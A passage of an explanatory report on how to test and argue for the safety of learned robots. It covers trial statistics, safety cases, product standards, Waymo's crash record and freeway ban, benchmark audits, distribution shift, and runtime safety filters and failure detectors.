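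Repeating the same arrangements can have a similar effect. In the towel-folding test, Snyder and colleagues used five starting arrangements ten times each. That works well for comparing two policies, since both face the same five. But suppose another robot completes 50 such trials without a failure. If failure depends mainly on the arrangement, as it did for the shirt-folding policies, those trials are closer to five independent trials than to 50. The upper limit on the robot's failure rate in new arrangements is then nearer to 45% than to 5.8%.

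The same applies to objects. The TRI team's tests on unfamiliar items used at least five new versions of each important object, so if failures depend mainly on the object, 50 trials could again amount to as few as five cases. To put a limit on the failure rate, testers therefore need new arrangements and objects, drawn at random from the conditions in which the robot will work. This partly conflicts with the rule about matched starting positions, but a paired test can satisfy both by testing every policy once on each new arrangement. *RoboArena* does roughly this, except that its evaluators choose the scenes themselves, which may not resemble a customer's kitchen.

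Missed failures weaken the result too. If observers notice only four out of five collisions, 50 trials without a recorded collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 7.3%, instead of 5.8%. The TRI team found disagreements among its own evaluators, which suggests that such mistakes are realistic even in a careful laboratory.

### Cost and danger

The usual objection to physical trials is that no one has the resources to run enough of them. Gao and colleagues note that attempts on a real robot use time, equipment, energy and often a person's attention, and that a failure can damage an object. Zhou and colleagues cite an evaluation of one policy and its competitors that took more than 2,500 runs and over 100 hours of human work. At that pace, 30,000 trials would take one person about 30 working weeks.

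Cost can also lead researchers to leave known errors in the evidence. After finishing its evaluations, the TRI team discovered that a bug had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Repeating the physical trials would have been too expensive, so the team checked the effect with a smaller experiment in simulation. The effect was small under normal conditions, but the model trained on correctly scaled data did better under distribution shift.

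Automation is one way to reduce the human work that repeated trials require. In *AutoEval*, an image-recognition model trained on about 1,000 example images classifies each attempt as a success or failure, and a second policy trained on about 100 demonstrations puts the objects back. Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human work. One station ran about 850 trials in 24 hours and needed a person three times, for about a minute each by the researchers' estimate. At that speed, 30,000 trials would take about five weeks on a single station.

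The automatic scores agreed well with human ones. Across six policies and five tasks, the correlation between their success rates averaged 0.942, where 1 would be perfect. But *AutoEval* measures success, and the way it handles accidents would be a problem in a safety test. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 trials of a task in which an arm puts a plastic aubergine in a sink, and found that many attempts had ended in motor failure after the arm hit its surroundings too hard. The system repeats such trials and leaves the failed attempts out of the success rate. Users do receive a count of motor resets, but anyone making a safety claim would have to put those attempts back in.

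Researchers have partly addressed the danger of the trials themselves. *AutoEval* confines the arm to a fixed region so that a bad policy can't wreck the station. In *RoboArena*, a specially trained evaluator first tries each new policy on a few scenes and tasks, ready to intervene, and only policies that pass go to the other evaluators. These precautions also change what the trials measure. A clean record inside a fixed region depends on both the policy and the boundary, and trials of screened policies provide no evidence about the ones that failed the screening.

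Cheap, sturdy props make failures even less expensive. The bowl in Kress-Gazit and colleagues' pushing task held fake fruit. An arm can drop a plastic aubergine thousands of times at almost no cost, but the drops won't show what happens with a full glass. More stations and cheaper props don't make it acceptable to run repeated trials that could injure people. No laboratory could let a child lean into the path of a moving arm 30,000 times to find out how often it fails to stop.

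## The case for a full safety argument and an operating record

Safety engineers write a safety case to argue that a robot arm will stop for a child, because they don't expect one experiment to settle the question. They divide the question into smaller claims that people can test without endangering anyone, such as claims about how often the robot detects a child-sized dummy and how far the arm travels after a stop command, and then explain how those claims combine.

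*Embodied AI in Action* (2026) reports on a panel at that year's SAE World Congress, an automotive engineering conference. The panelists argued that companies can't prove perfect performance in changing environments, so they should build confidence from layers of evidence, including scenario tests, simulation, operating data, backup systems, monitoring and clear operating limits. Sinha and colleagues reach a similar view of household robots. They call real-world safety testing "unsafe by definition", so a safety case has to rely on simulation, written tests of the robot's judgement and a limited number of well-designed physical trials.

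### A safety case for a kitchen robot

Suppose a company wants to sell a one-armed wheeled robot that clears the table, wipes the counters and loads the dishwasher in private homes. The table below shows how the parts of a safety case would address one hazard, a scald from a hot pan. The robot and all its figures are invented.

| Part of the safety case | For the kitchen robot | What a research paper could supply |
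|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Private kitchens with level floors, where adults and children may walk in | The conditions of its own tests |
| Hazards | Scalds, cuts, broken glass, trips, mixed cleaning products, spoiled food | Methods for finding hazards, and examples |
| Acceptable risk | At most one scald a year among 10,000 robots | Nothing, because this is a decision for the company, regulators and the public |
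| Risk reduction | An infrared sensor that stops the arm from lifting anything hot | A tested design |
| Evidence | How often the sensor misses a hot pan, and how often the arm spills one | Most of it, if the paper tested the same robot and software |
| Argument about the remaining risk | Why these figures together keep scalds within the limit | Some of the reasoning, but not the final judgement |
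| Monitoring after release | Spills, sensor faults and near misses in customers' homes | Methods for detecting failures, but no record of this product |

The operating conditions determine what the rest of the case has to cover. If the company excludes homes with small children, it needs no evidence about those homes, but then the robot or its owner has to notice when a child visits, because a condition that nobody can check doesn't reduce the risk.

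To find hazards, *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) has a language model examine each command at three levels: the task, the surroundings and the user. At each level the model checks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, which gives 12 combinations. For "wipe the counter", the surroundings might include a hot hob, and the user might be a toddler who can reach the spray. Some hazards require changing the hardware or the robot's duties. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot that can't smell won't detect spoiled milk before serving it.

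This step is much harder for a robot that accepts open-ended instructions. According to *ARGOS* (2026), conventional hazard analysis works through a fixed list of functions, which such a robot lacks. The ARGOS method breaks an instruction into detailed properties of the things it mentions, uses a language model to generate plausible accidents, and turns general safety standards into specific requirements. It found rare risks better than the methods it was compared with. But Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every common-sense constraint, which is one reason to monitor robots after release.

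Gao and colleagues define safety as keeping risks within stated limits, and here the limit is one scald a year. Suppose owners ask each of the 10,000 robots to move a hot pan 50 times a year, and one time in five somebody is close enough to be scalded. That makes 100,000 dangerous requests a year. If the arm spills one pan in 1,000, about 100 people a year are scalded. A sensor that detects 99 of every 100 hot pans reduces that to one.

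Splitting the claim in two also greatly reduces the number of trials needed. The company would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to show directly that a dangerous request leads to a scald at most once in 100,000 times. Testing the parts separately takes about 3,000 carries without a spill and 300 hot pans without a miss, and nobody has to stand near the pan. The conclusion is slightly weaker, because two limits that each have 95% confidence are only guaranteed to hold together with 90% confidence.

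The saving depends on the arm and the sensor failing independently. Suppose that in one request in 10,000, steam in the kitchen blinds both the camera and the infrared sensor, and the robot lifts the pan and spills it. Those requests alone would cause ten scalds a year, and neither set of tests would reveal the problem if the laboratory was free of steam. A safety case has to justify the assumption of independence, which a paper about one component has little reason to examine.

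Safeguards can also create hazards. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, describe a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its software had misclassified the situation and begun to pull over instead of staying where it was. Staying still can also be wrong, as when a robot is holding a hot pan over someone's lap. Kim and colleagues regard handing control to a person as the most reliable response once a robot can't justify continuing alone. They add that timing the handover is difficult, because an unsafe course of action often looks reasonable until it is too late to recover. In a home, a handover may also fail because the only person nearby is asleep.

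When the software changes, parts of the safety case need new evidence. If the company retrains the policy, the 3,000 carries no longer count, but the sensor tests remain valid as long as the sensor and its code are unchanged. This gives developers a practical reason to keep safeguards separate from the learned policy.

### Audits and grades of severity

*Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) argues for auditing learned robots before release because training gives weak guarantees, or none, about how they will behave. A reward for putting a cup of water in the right place doesn't stop the robot from spilling water on a laptop. Safe behaviour might mean moving the laptop first, which is hard to specify as a constraint.

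In the proposed audit, several people watch the robot perform each task. They divide its behaviour into stretches and mark each one as acceptable, or as unsafe or contrary to what people want. The share of acceptable stretches for each task goes on a specification sheet that comes with the robot. An example sheet gives one task a score of 0.87 and another 0.52, so a buyer can see which jobs to give the robot. Auditors could also replace the robot's reward function during training when they see bad behaviour.

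A buyer would learn more from the sheet than from a single success rate, but the sheet shares some of its weaknesses. A robot that behaves well for 99 stretches and pours boiling water on someone in the hundredth scores 0.99. The range printed beside each score measures disagreement among the auditors, so a narrow range shows that they agreed about the runs they saw, not that the robot would behave the same way next week. Bharadhwaj presents the scheme as a starting point and says it isn't practical as described, partly because nobody can watch a robot train for days.

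Sinha and colleagues address the boiling water problem by asking for measurements graded by severity. Suppose an update reduces the kitchen robot's failures from 50 to 30 per 10,000 tasks. If the 50 were all dropped spoons and the 30 include two scalds, the failure rate has fallen by 40% but the robot may have become more dangerous. Separate counts for each level of severity would reveal the scalds. They would also show how little is known about the worst category, because two scalds could be bad luck.

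They also want evaluation to be continuous, as it is for driverless cars, instead of done once before release. They consider it a central difficulty to combine large but imperfect offline tests with a few physical ones in a statistically sound way. Both papers argue from examples, and neither tests whether audits or graded evaluation prevent accidents.

### What product rules ask for

Companies that sell robots already have to deal with standards and laws, some of which require much of this argument. Standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

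| Rule | What it covers | Status | Treatment of learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and the installations around them | Published in 2025 | No requirements specific to learned policies |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, including mobile servants | Published in 2014; ISO has since worked on a broader revision for service robots | Treats wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard, but predates today's learned policies |
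| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively | In development | Not yet settled |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, chiefly driverless vehicles | First published in 2020 | Requires the safety case to address machine learning |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the European Union | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Requires outside assessment of some learned safety functions |

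ISO 10218 mostly avoids having to address learning, because its requirements for protective stops and for limits on speed and force apply whatever program moves the arm. These requirements are a sensible way to prevent crushing injuries, but they wouldn't stop a robot from serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. The standard also excludes consumer products, so it doesn't cover the kitchen robot. ISO 13482 fits that robot better. It requires manufacturers to reduce the risk from wrong decisions, but doesn't specify how many trials of a neural network would be enough.

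Robots that balance actively need a separate standard because the usual emergency measure, cutting the power, can hurt people. A bolted-down arm with brakes stays still without power, but a two-legged robot may fall on someone nearby. ISO 25785-1, now being drafted, therefore has to define a safe stop for a machine that needs power to stay upright.

UL 4600 comes closest to the view described here. It requires a safety case with independent assessment and continued monitoring in use, and it lists topics the safety case has to cover, including training data. The developer has to propose and defend a pass mark, such as a maximum crash rate, because the standard doesn't set one. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard and accept different levels of risk.

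The EU Machinery Regulation legally requires manufacturers to consider hazards from foreseeable changes in a machine's behaviour, and a machine that adapts must stay within its defined task and movement space. An outside body must assess systems that perform a safety function and have "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. That requirement applies if the kitchen robot uses an adaptive neural network to decide which pans are hot, but not if its heat sensor trips at a fixed temperature, even though the policy that controls how the robot carries the pan is entirely learned. The wording is less clear about a network that the company trains before sale and then leaves unchanged.

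### Driverless cars and 271 million miles

Driverless cars have a much longer operating record than any kitchen robot. In their 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove they were safe by testing alone. The American traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the same failure-free bound that applies to robot trials, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other evidence as well.

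Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to its own analysis, its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less common. The analysis counts crashes regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was inside or outside the car.

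Waymo chose the method, so its assumptions deserve a check. The company raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, which is still large. Waymo made no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag went off, and the reduction there was also 82%. It publishes the underlying data so others can repeat the calculation.

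The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also provided an outside check in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report. The second figure is based on only 64 Waymo crashes. The researchers also relied on Waymo for the mileage, which it publishes voluntarily and other companies don't. They judged the federal reporting system inadequate for continuous monitoring as fleets grow.

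This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do on the same city streets. The evidence is weaker on deaths, since the total mileage is still slightly below Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and Waymo says it can't yet draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone. The results also combine many versions of the software, so they are better evidence about the fleet's history than about the latest release. The reduction varied widely by type of crash, with injury crashes at intersections 96% less common than for human drivers but rear-end crashes only 48% less common.

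Waymo's freeway pause in November 2026 exposed a different gap. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets but continued rides on city streets.

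None of this would have changed the 82%, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it says it has driven too few miles. Even with freeways included, the Route 101 incident would not have added to the crash count, because the company says there was no collision and nobody was hurt. The DMV was concerned instead about "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, which had continued despite corrective measures, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

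Waymo had warnings earlier in the year. Potter writes that it paused freeway rides in May, filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones, and then resumed service. A person walking among the cones could have been killed on any of those occasions, so a regulator that waited for the crash rate to rise would have acted too late. The pause doesn't show that Waymo's cars crash more often on freeways than human drivers do. The equivalent record for the kitchen robot would be a count of hot pans that the sensor missed, including those that nobody spilled.

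### Persuasion, delay and unfinished products

Waymo says it bases its claim that a release is safe enough on its safety case, not its crash statistics, yet its cars kept entering work zones. The people who write a safety case usually want to release the product, and they choose which hazards to list and which evidence to attach.

A long operating record can weaken a safety argument if people treat it as a reason not to look for hazards. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) investigated a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The review found that work on the safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for some 30 years. A careful analysis would have found the fire hazard.

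Supporters of safety cases answer that independent reviewers should try to break the argument, which is easier when its assumptions are written down. For example, anyone can boil a kettle next to the kitchen robot to test the claim that its arm and sensor fail independently. An explicit case also makes it easier to identify which claim failed. Before Waymo's driverless cars return to California's freeways, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. These claims are specific enough for somebody to check the evidence. This is a good answer as long as outsiders can see the case itself, because a summary on a company's website gives them much less to check.

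Critics also complain that standards lag behind the technology, and the dates in the table support this. A manufacturer could meet every clause of a standard from 2014 and still know little about how a vision-language-action model will respond to an unusual request. But a safety case can go beyond the standards, and UL 4600 avoids part of the problem by specifying what the argument must cover but not which technology to use. The drawback is that assessors need enough expertise to judge an unfamiliar method without a pass mark.

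Researchers can fairly object that a laboratory prototype has no customers, final design or settled operating conditions, and that a full safety case would take a lot of effort for a machine that may never leave the lab. Sinha and colleagues argue, however, that safety can't wait until a capable robot exists, because early choices of data, sensors and architecture limit what later engineers can do. The two positions are compatible. A paper that measures how often a sensor misses hot pans provides useful evidence for someone else's safety case, as long as it doesn't claim that the whole robot is safe.

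The harder objection is that a company can only collect an operating record by exposing people to the robot. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing driverless cars that are only slightly better than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. That argument depends on human driving being dangerous. Clearing a table by hand seriously injures few people, so a kitchen robot has far less harm to prevent, and there is no kitchen equivalent of police crash records to compare it with.

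A small first release could provide evidence of safety if the company counts sensor misses as well as scalds. With 200 robots and the figures above, the company would expect one scald in 50 years, so a year without one would be almost no evidence that the robots are safe. In that year the same robots would receive 10,000 requests to move a hot pan, and the sensor should miss the heat in about 100 of those cases. If a second thermometer recorded 300 misses, the company would know within months that its safety case was wrong, probably before anyone was hurt.

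## Does safe behaviour carry over to new environments?

The kitchen robot's safety case covers private kitchens in general, but the robot's makers can test it in only a few. For the others, they have to assume the robot will behave as it did in the tests. How well a test supports that assumption depends on how much its conditions differ from those in training.

In robot learning papers, "new" and "unseen" can describe anything from a plate that has moved a centimetre to a house the robot has never entered. The table separates four degrees of novelty.

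| Degree of novelty | Example for the table-clearing arm | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random draws from the training distribution | The same dishes, at random positions in the same region | The policy hasn't just memorised particular starting positions | Anything that stayed fixed in training |
| New objects or layouts | Unfamiliar glasses, or a bin on the other side | The policy copes with variety of the kind tested | Objects and layouts unlike the tested ones |
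| A named shift | Dimmer light, a more slippery table or more people around it | The policy tolerates that change, up to the size tested | Other changes, and several changes at once |
| A new site | A canteen in another city | The policy copes with many changes together, including some that nobody listed | Sites unlike the ones sampled |

A policy that passes at one degree of novelty may fail at another. The shirt-folding policy failed all eight runs after a lab reorganisation, even though it was still at its original site. Hsu and colleagues' statistical bound for unseen rooms covers only the lowest degree, where the new rooms come from the same distribution as the training rooms. The number of test cases also matters, and many of the papers in Abuelsamen's survey tested only a few unfamiliar objects.

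### An audit of five benchmarks

The most common test of vision-language-action models (VLAs) is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm follows instructions such as putting a bottle in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with slightly different starting positions. A LIBERO score therefore measures performance in situations that barely differ from training.

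Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) audited LIBERO and four other simulated benchmarks in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* They counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. To find out what a high score requires, they built a deliberately simple model with 0.09 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), compared with 7 billion in OpenVLA, a widely used VLA. The small model had no language encoder and looked up each task by number instead of reading the instruction. The exception was SimplerEnv, where the model received the text because there is no small fixed set of instructions.

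| Benchmark | Small model | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, spatial tasks | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO, object tasks | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO, goal tasks | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO, long tasks | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, new table | 3.24 of 5 tasks | 4.78 of 5 tasks |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | 59.4% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv | 0.0% | 97.9% |

The small model's LIBERO scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers saved several versions during training and reported the one that did best on the test. The final versions averaged 95.1%, compared with 97.6% for the reported ones. Jiang and colleagues argue that reporting the best version is fair, since the benchmark allows it and they only want to show that a shortcut exists, not that other high-scoring models lack ability. Still, a high LIBERO score is no evidence that a robot would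 understand an instruction to put down a knife.

They also checked claims to have beaten the previous best result. The published averages alone were enough to establish significance at the 5% level for only 19.8% of these claims on LIBERO, 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Many of the other claims may be correct, but an average doesn't show whether two policies failed in the same places. Suppose an old policy succeeds from 95 of 100 starting positions and a new one from 98. This gain passes their test if the new policy fails only where the old one also failed, but not if both its failures come from positions where the old one succeeded.

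The most striking result came from CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated arm attempts chains of five tasks and is scored on the average number it completes. In training, the blocks on the table can start anywhere within a range, but the official test always puts them in the same places. When the researchers drew new starting positions from the training range, the score of X-VLA, a vision-language-action model, fell from 4.17 to 3.14. It finished all five tasks in 459 of 1,000 chains, down from 709. The scores of two older policies fell from 3.24 to 2.50 and from 2.37 to 1.87.

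Jiang and colleagues attribute these losses to overfitting, where models adapt too closely to a narrow test, and note that newer policies lose more. However, the three losses are proportionally similar, at 25%, 23% and 21%. Part of the drop may be because the redrawn positions are harder. Either way, anyone relying on the official score would expect too much of the robot, even with blocks in positions it could have encountered in training. The policies had apparently not memorised individual test cases, because new samples from the benchmarks' own generators barely changed the scores on LIBERO or CALVIN.

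SimplerEnv has a different weakness, which is that it lets developers train on any data. X-VLA succeeded in 92 of 96 tests, but four tiny policies together succeeded in 91. The researchers trained each policy on one task, using 120 scripted demonstrations recorded within a few millimetres of the official test positions. A count of collisions could mislead readers in the same way, so researchers who claim safety in new conditions have to report how close their training data came to the test conditions.

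### Moved cameras and missing bottles

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested models under seven kinds of change to LIBERO: camera position, the robot's starting pose, lighting, background, image noise, object layout and the wording of instructions. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao et al., 2026) ran the same test on six models available in July 2026. The table gives success rates for two models from the original study and the three newer ones whose runs most closely followed the official procedure.

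| Model | Tested | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2025 | 94% | 16% | 7% | 80% | 70% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2025 | 97% | 60% | 37% | 86% | 77% |
| π0.5 | 2026 | 97% | 71% | 75% | 97% | 86% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2026 | 98% | 64% | 38% | 95% | 75% |
| FastWAM | 2026 | 97% | 45% | 72% | 94% | 79% |

The newer models handle changes in lighting well, but moving the camera or the arm still causes many failures. All six models in the 2026 study scored between 96.5% and 98.1% without changes. Their averages over the six shifts other than wording ranged from 70.7% to 85.3%. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored highest without changes but averaged only 73.9% over those six shifts, although Wang and colleagues list that result as awaiting verification. In October, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported a higher average of 87.8% over all seven shifts, including 96.2% when the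 arm started in a different pose.

Some models were ignoring their instructions, which is why changes in wording at first seemed to matter little. Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO's object tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and models tended to carry out the original task. A household robot with this fault might fetch a knife when someone asked for a spoon.

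Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem with vision. They removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the robot still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on air. When they put a can of soup there, the robot grasped the soup.

The LIBERO-PRO benchmark is harder than LIBERO-Plus because it moves the objects the robot needs and changes the task itself. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports that its model succeeds 98.4% of the time without changes, 8.8% with objects in new positions and 5.0% with altered tasks. Other recent models do better under these changes. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports an average of 45.0% for its model across swapped positions and redirected instructions, compared with 11.0% for π0.5. *RageVLA* (November 2026) reports 65% across new positions, tasks and surroundings, while the earlier models it can be compared with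 reached at most 25%.

π0.5 succeeds in 86% of runs when LIBERO-Plus changes the layout but in only about 21% when LIBERO-PRO swaps object positions. One likely reason is that the LIBERO-Plus layout category mixes two changes, adding extra objects and moving the target. Fei and colleagues found that extra objects made little difference to several models, while moving the target caused large drops. A claim that a robot is robust to new layouts therefore means little unless the paper says what moved and how far.

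Scores on a fixed set of shifts also become less informative once developers optimize for them. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) reports that the designers of the VLANeXt model tried many combinations of design choices and kept the one that scored best on LIBERO-Plus, which tests seven kinds of shift. The model's 83.9% score is real progress on those seven, but it's weaker evidence about how the model would handle a shift the benchmark doesn't include.

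### Homes absent from training

A robot in a new home faces unfamiliar furniture, lighting and objects at once. *π0.5* (2025) reports that in three real homes absent from the training data, robots consistently succeeded at putting dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. The researchers made their detailed comparisons in mock kitchens and bedrooms, which were also new to the model.

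The tests in three homes are much better evidence about household use than a LIBERO score. They also show that the fragility found on LIBERO-PRO doesn't apply to every version of π0.5, since the version tested there had been adapted to LIBERO's narrow set of scenes. But three homes are a small sample, however many runs the robot completes in each. Suppose some homes contain something that makes the robot dangerous, such as a glass door it can't detect. Even if the researchers had picked three homes at random and found no danger in any, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of dangerous homes would be 63%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 homes without a problem. The published results also measure completed tasks, so they don't show how often the robots bumped into furniture while doing them.

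Humanoid robots show a steeper decline. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compares twelve policies for humanoids that walk and handle objects. The policy that did best on unfamiliar tasks succeeded in 25.2% of its trials on them, compared with 80.2% on familiar tasks. When both the task and the scene were unfamiliar, the highest average success rate was 15.5%.

### Falls in success and rises in harm

A robot whose success rate drops from 95% to 40% may or may not have become more dangerous. A robot that fails by freezing is usually safe, but one that keeps reaching for a missing bottle may knock over whatever now stands there. Wang and colleagues warn that their scores don't measure how severe collisions are or how close people are, and must not be used to justify unsupervised physical deployment. Behaviour can also get worse in runs that still succeed, so *Is Success All You Need?* examines successful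 runs separately.

In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) counted harmful failures and timeouts separately. They trained a policy for a simulated four-legged robot on five maps, with a safety filter that checks whether the robot could still stop before hitting anything. A run counted as a failure if the robot collided, fell or touched the outer wall. With the filter on, 0.3% of runs on the training maps were failures. They then ran 500 tests on each of three new maps. They also tested a version of the policy trained without the reward term that discourages relying on the filter.

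| New map | Full method: failures | Full method: timeouts | Without that reward: failures | Without that reward: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More obstacles, start and goal reversed | 1.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Narrower passages | 11.4% | 0% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| New obstacle sizes, a square obstacle and tighter gaps | 38.6% | 0% | 20.6% | 3.2% |

The full method never timed out, so every unsuccessful run ended in a collision or a fall. These harmful failures were more than a hundred times as common on the hardest new map as on the training maps. On the easiest new map, the full method reached the goal more often than the other version (98.8% of runs against 95.6%) but had six harmful failures to the other's one, too few to settle which version is safer there. On the map with narrower passages, the full method had about 57 harmful failures and the other version had about 9.

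The filter was running throughout these tests. Its safety theorem describes an idealised robot under continuous control, whereas the simulated one received new commands ten times a second and could detect obstacles only within five metres. These simplifications may matter much more in a narrow gap than in open space. Cinun and Hu also tested a physical robot on two layouts, and it succeeded in 22 of 30 runs on one and 23 of 30 on the other. The main results give only success rates, so the 15 unsuccessful runs could have been collisions or harmless timeouts.

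*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests whether safety limits learned in training still hold elsewhere, though in medicine rather than robotics. The researchers used eight safe RL algorithms, including several of those compared in CRAX, to train policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. They trained each policy on one patient over simulated days, then tested it on unseen patients for a week at a time.

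Eight algorithms were meant to keep patients' blood glucose in the healthy range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk score below 5. On the training patients, seven met both targets on average, but on unseen patients, all seven missed both. With FOCOPS, for example, time in the healthy range fell from 88% to 75%, and the risk score rose from 3.5 to 6.3. These changes directly measure harm to a patient, unlike a lower success rate for a robot arm.

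The experiment was severe because training on a single patient does little to prepare a policy for others, and the longer tests may have added to the losses. A robot trained in hundreds of kitchens might lose far less. But the algorithms are general-purpose, and meeting an average cost limit during training does not guarantee meeting it with a different patient or in a different kitchen.

Some safety rules carry over to larger problems. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports almost perfect safety rates for a policy trained with three simulated robots and three obstacles, then tested with up to 21 robots or obstacles. The learned policy chooses where each robot should go next, while a fixed controller keeps the robot away from its nearest neighbours. The required gap includes the braking distance $v^2/(2a)$,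 where $v$ is the robot's closing speed and $a$ is its maximum deceleration.

That formula is the same for three robots as for 21, which probably explains much of the result. Crowding only makes the rule apply more often, whereas a slippery floor could make it wrong. If a wet floor halves a robot's braking deceleration, its stopping distance doubles, and a controller still using the old value would leave too small a gap.

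### Broader data, filters and failure detectors

Robots will probably get better at behaving safely in new environments, because developers can train them on more varied data, add a safety filter, and use a detector that warns when a run is going wrong.

Recent results on LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, and π0.5's performance in new homes, suggest that varied training can make robots much more competent. They provide much less evidence about harm. A robot that completes more tasks in unfamiliar kitchens may also make fewer dangerous mistakes, but researchers have to count those mistakes to find out.

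Runtime filters have more direct support. Kwon and colleagues added one that forecasts a patient's glucose from recent readings and discourages doses it predicts would be unsafe. For patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, an algorithm called CPO kept glucose in the healthy range 95% of the time with the filter, 13.5 percentage points more than without it. Another algorithm, FOCOPS, gained only 3.5 points and still missed both targets. The filter adjusts the probabilities of actions the policy already proposes, so it can do little for a policy whose proposals are mostly bad.

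*Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026) describes a test on a physical humanoid, using the same ten start and goal positions with a filter on and off. Among familiar, solid obstacles, the robot hit nothing in either case, so that test alone would have shown no benefit from the filter. The researchers then added ladders with cardboard tubes sticking out and thin tubes hanging at head height. Among these obstacles, the filter helped the robot avoid collisions, but it took longer to reach its goal.

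Learned safety checks can fail in new places along with the policies they supervise. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) examines NavDP, a navigation system with a learned model that estimates whether a path is safe. In unfamiliar scenes, the model often underestimated the space the robot needed, and the robot scraped furniture or got stuck in narrow gaps. NavDP's success rate fell only from 60% to 52%, which reveals little about the scraping. Filters that calculate safety from measured distances may carry over better than learned ones, but SAFTER's robot used such a filter and still collided often on the hardest map.

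Failure detectors have the same difficulty. One detector, SAFE, uses a VLA's internal activity to estimate the risk that the current run will fail. It sounds an alarm when the risk exceeds a threshold set using earlier runs, but that threshold may be wrong if conditions have changed. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) therefore added runs with extra objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold. It tested the detector on a physical arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting.

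Each detector's F1 score combines the share of its alarms that were correct with the share of failures it caught, and a perfect score is 1. When the arm ran π0, the extra data raised the score from 0.41 to 0.54, but an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73. With another policy, π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for constant alarms. These scores are averages over nine alarm settings, so a well-chosen setting could do better. Constant alarms would keep a robot that stopped at each one from ever finishing a task, but the comparison shows how unreliable the improved detector still was with π0. The detector also predicts whether the task will fail, so it would count a dropped spoon and a burned hand as the same kind of failure.

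## Do simulated safety results predict physical ones?

A robot trained only in simulation encounters new physics as well as new surroundings in any physical room. This difference affects tests as much as training. The collision counts in safe RL benchmarks, for example, come from simulated robots. To find out whether they predict collisions by physical robots, researchers have to run the same policy in simulation and on a physical robot and compare the results.

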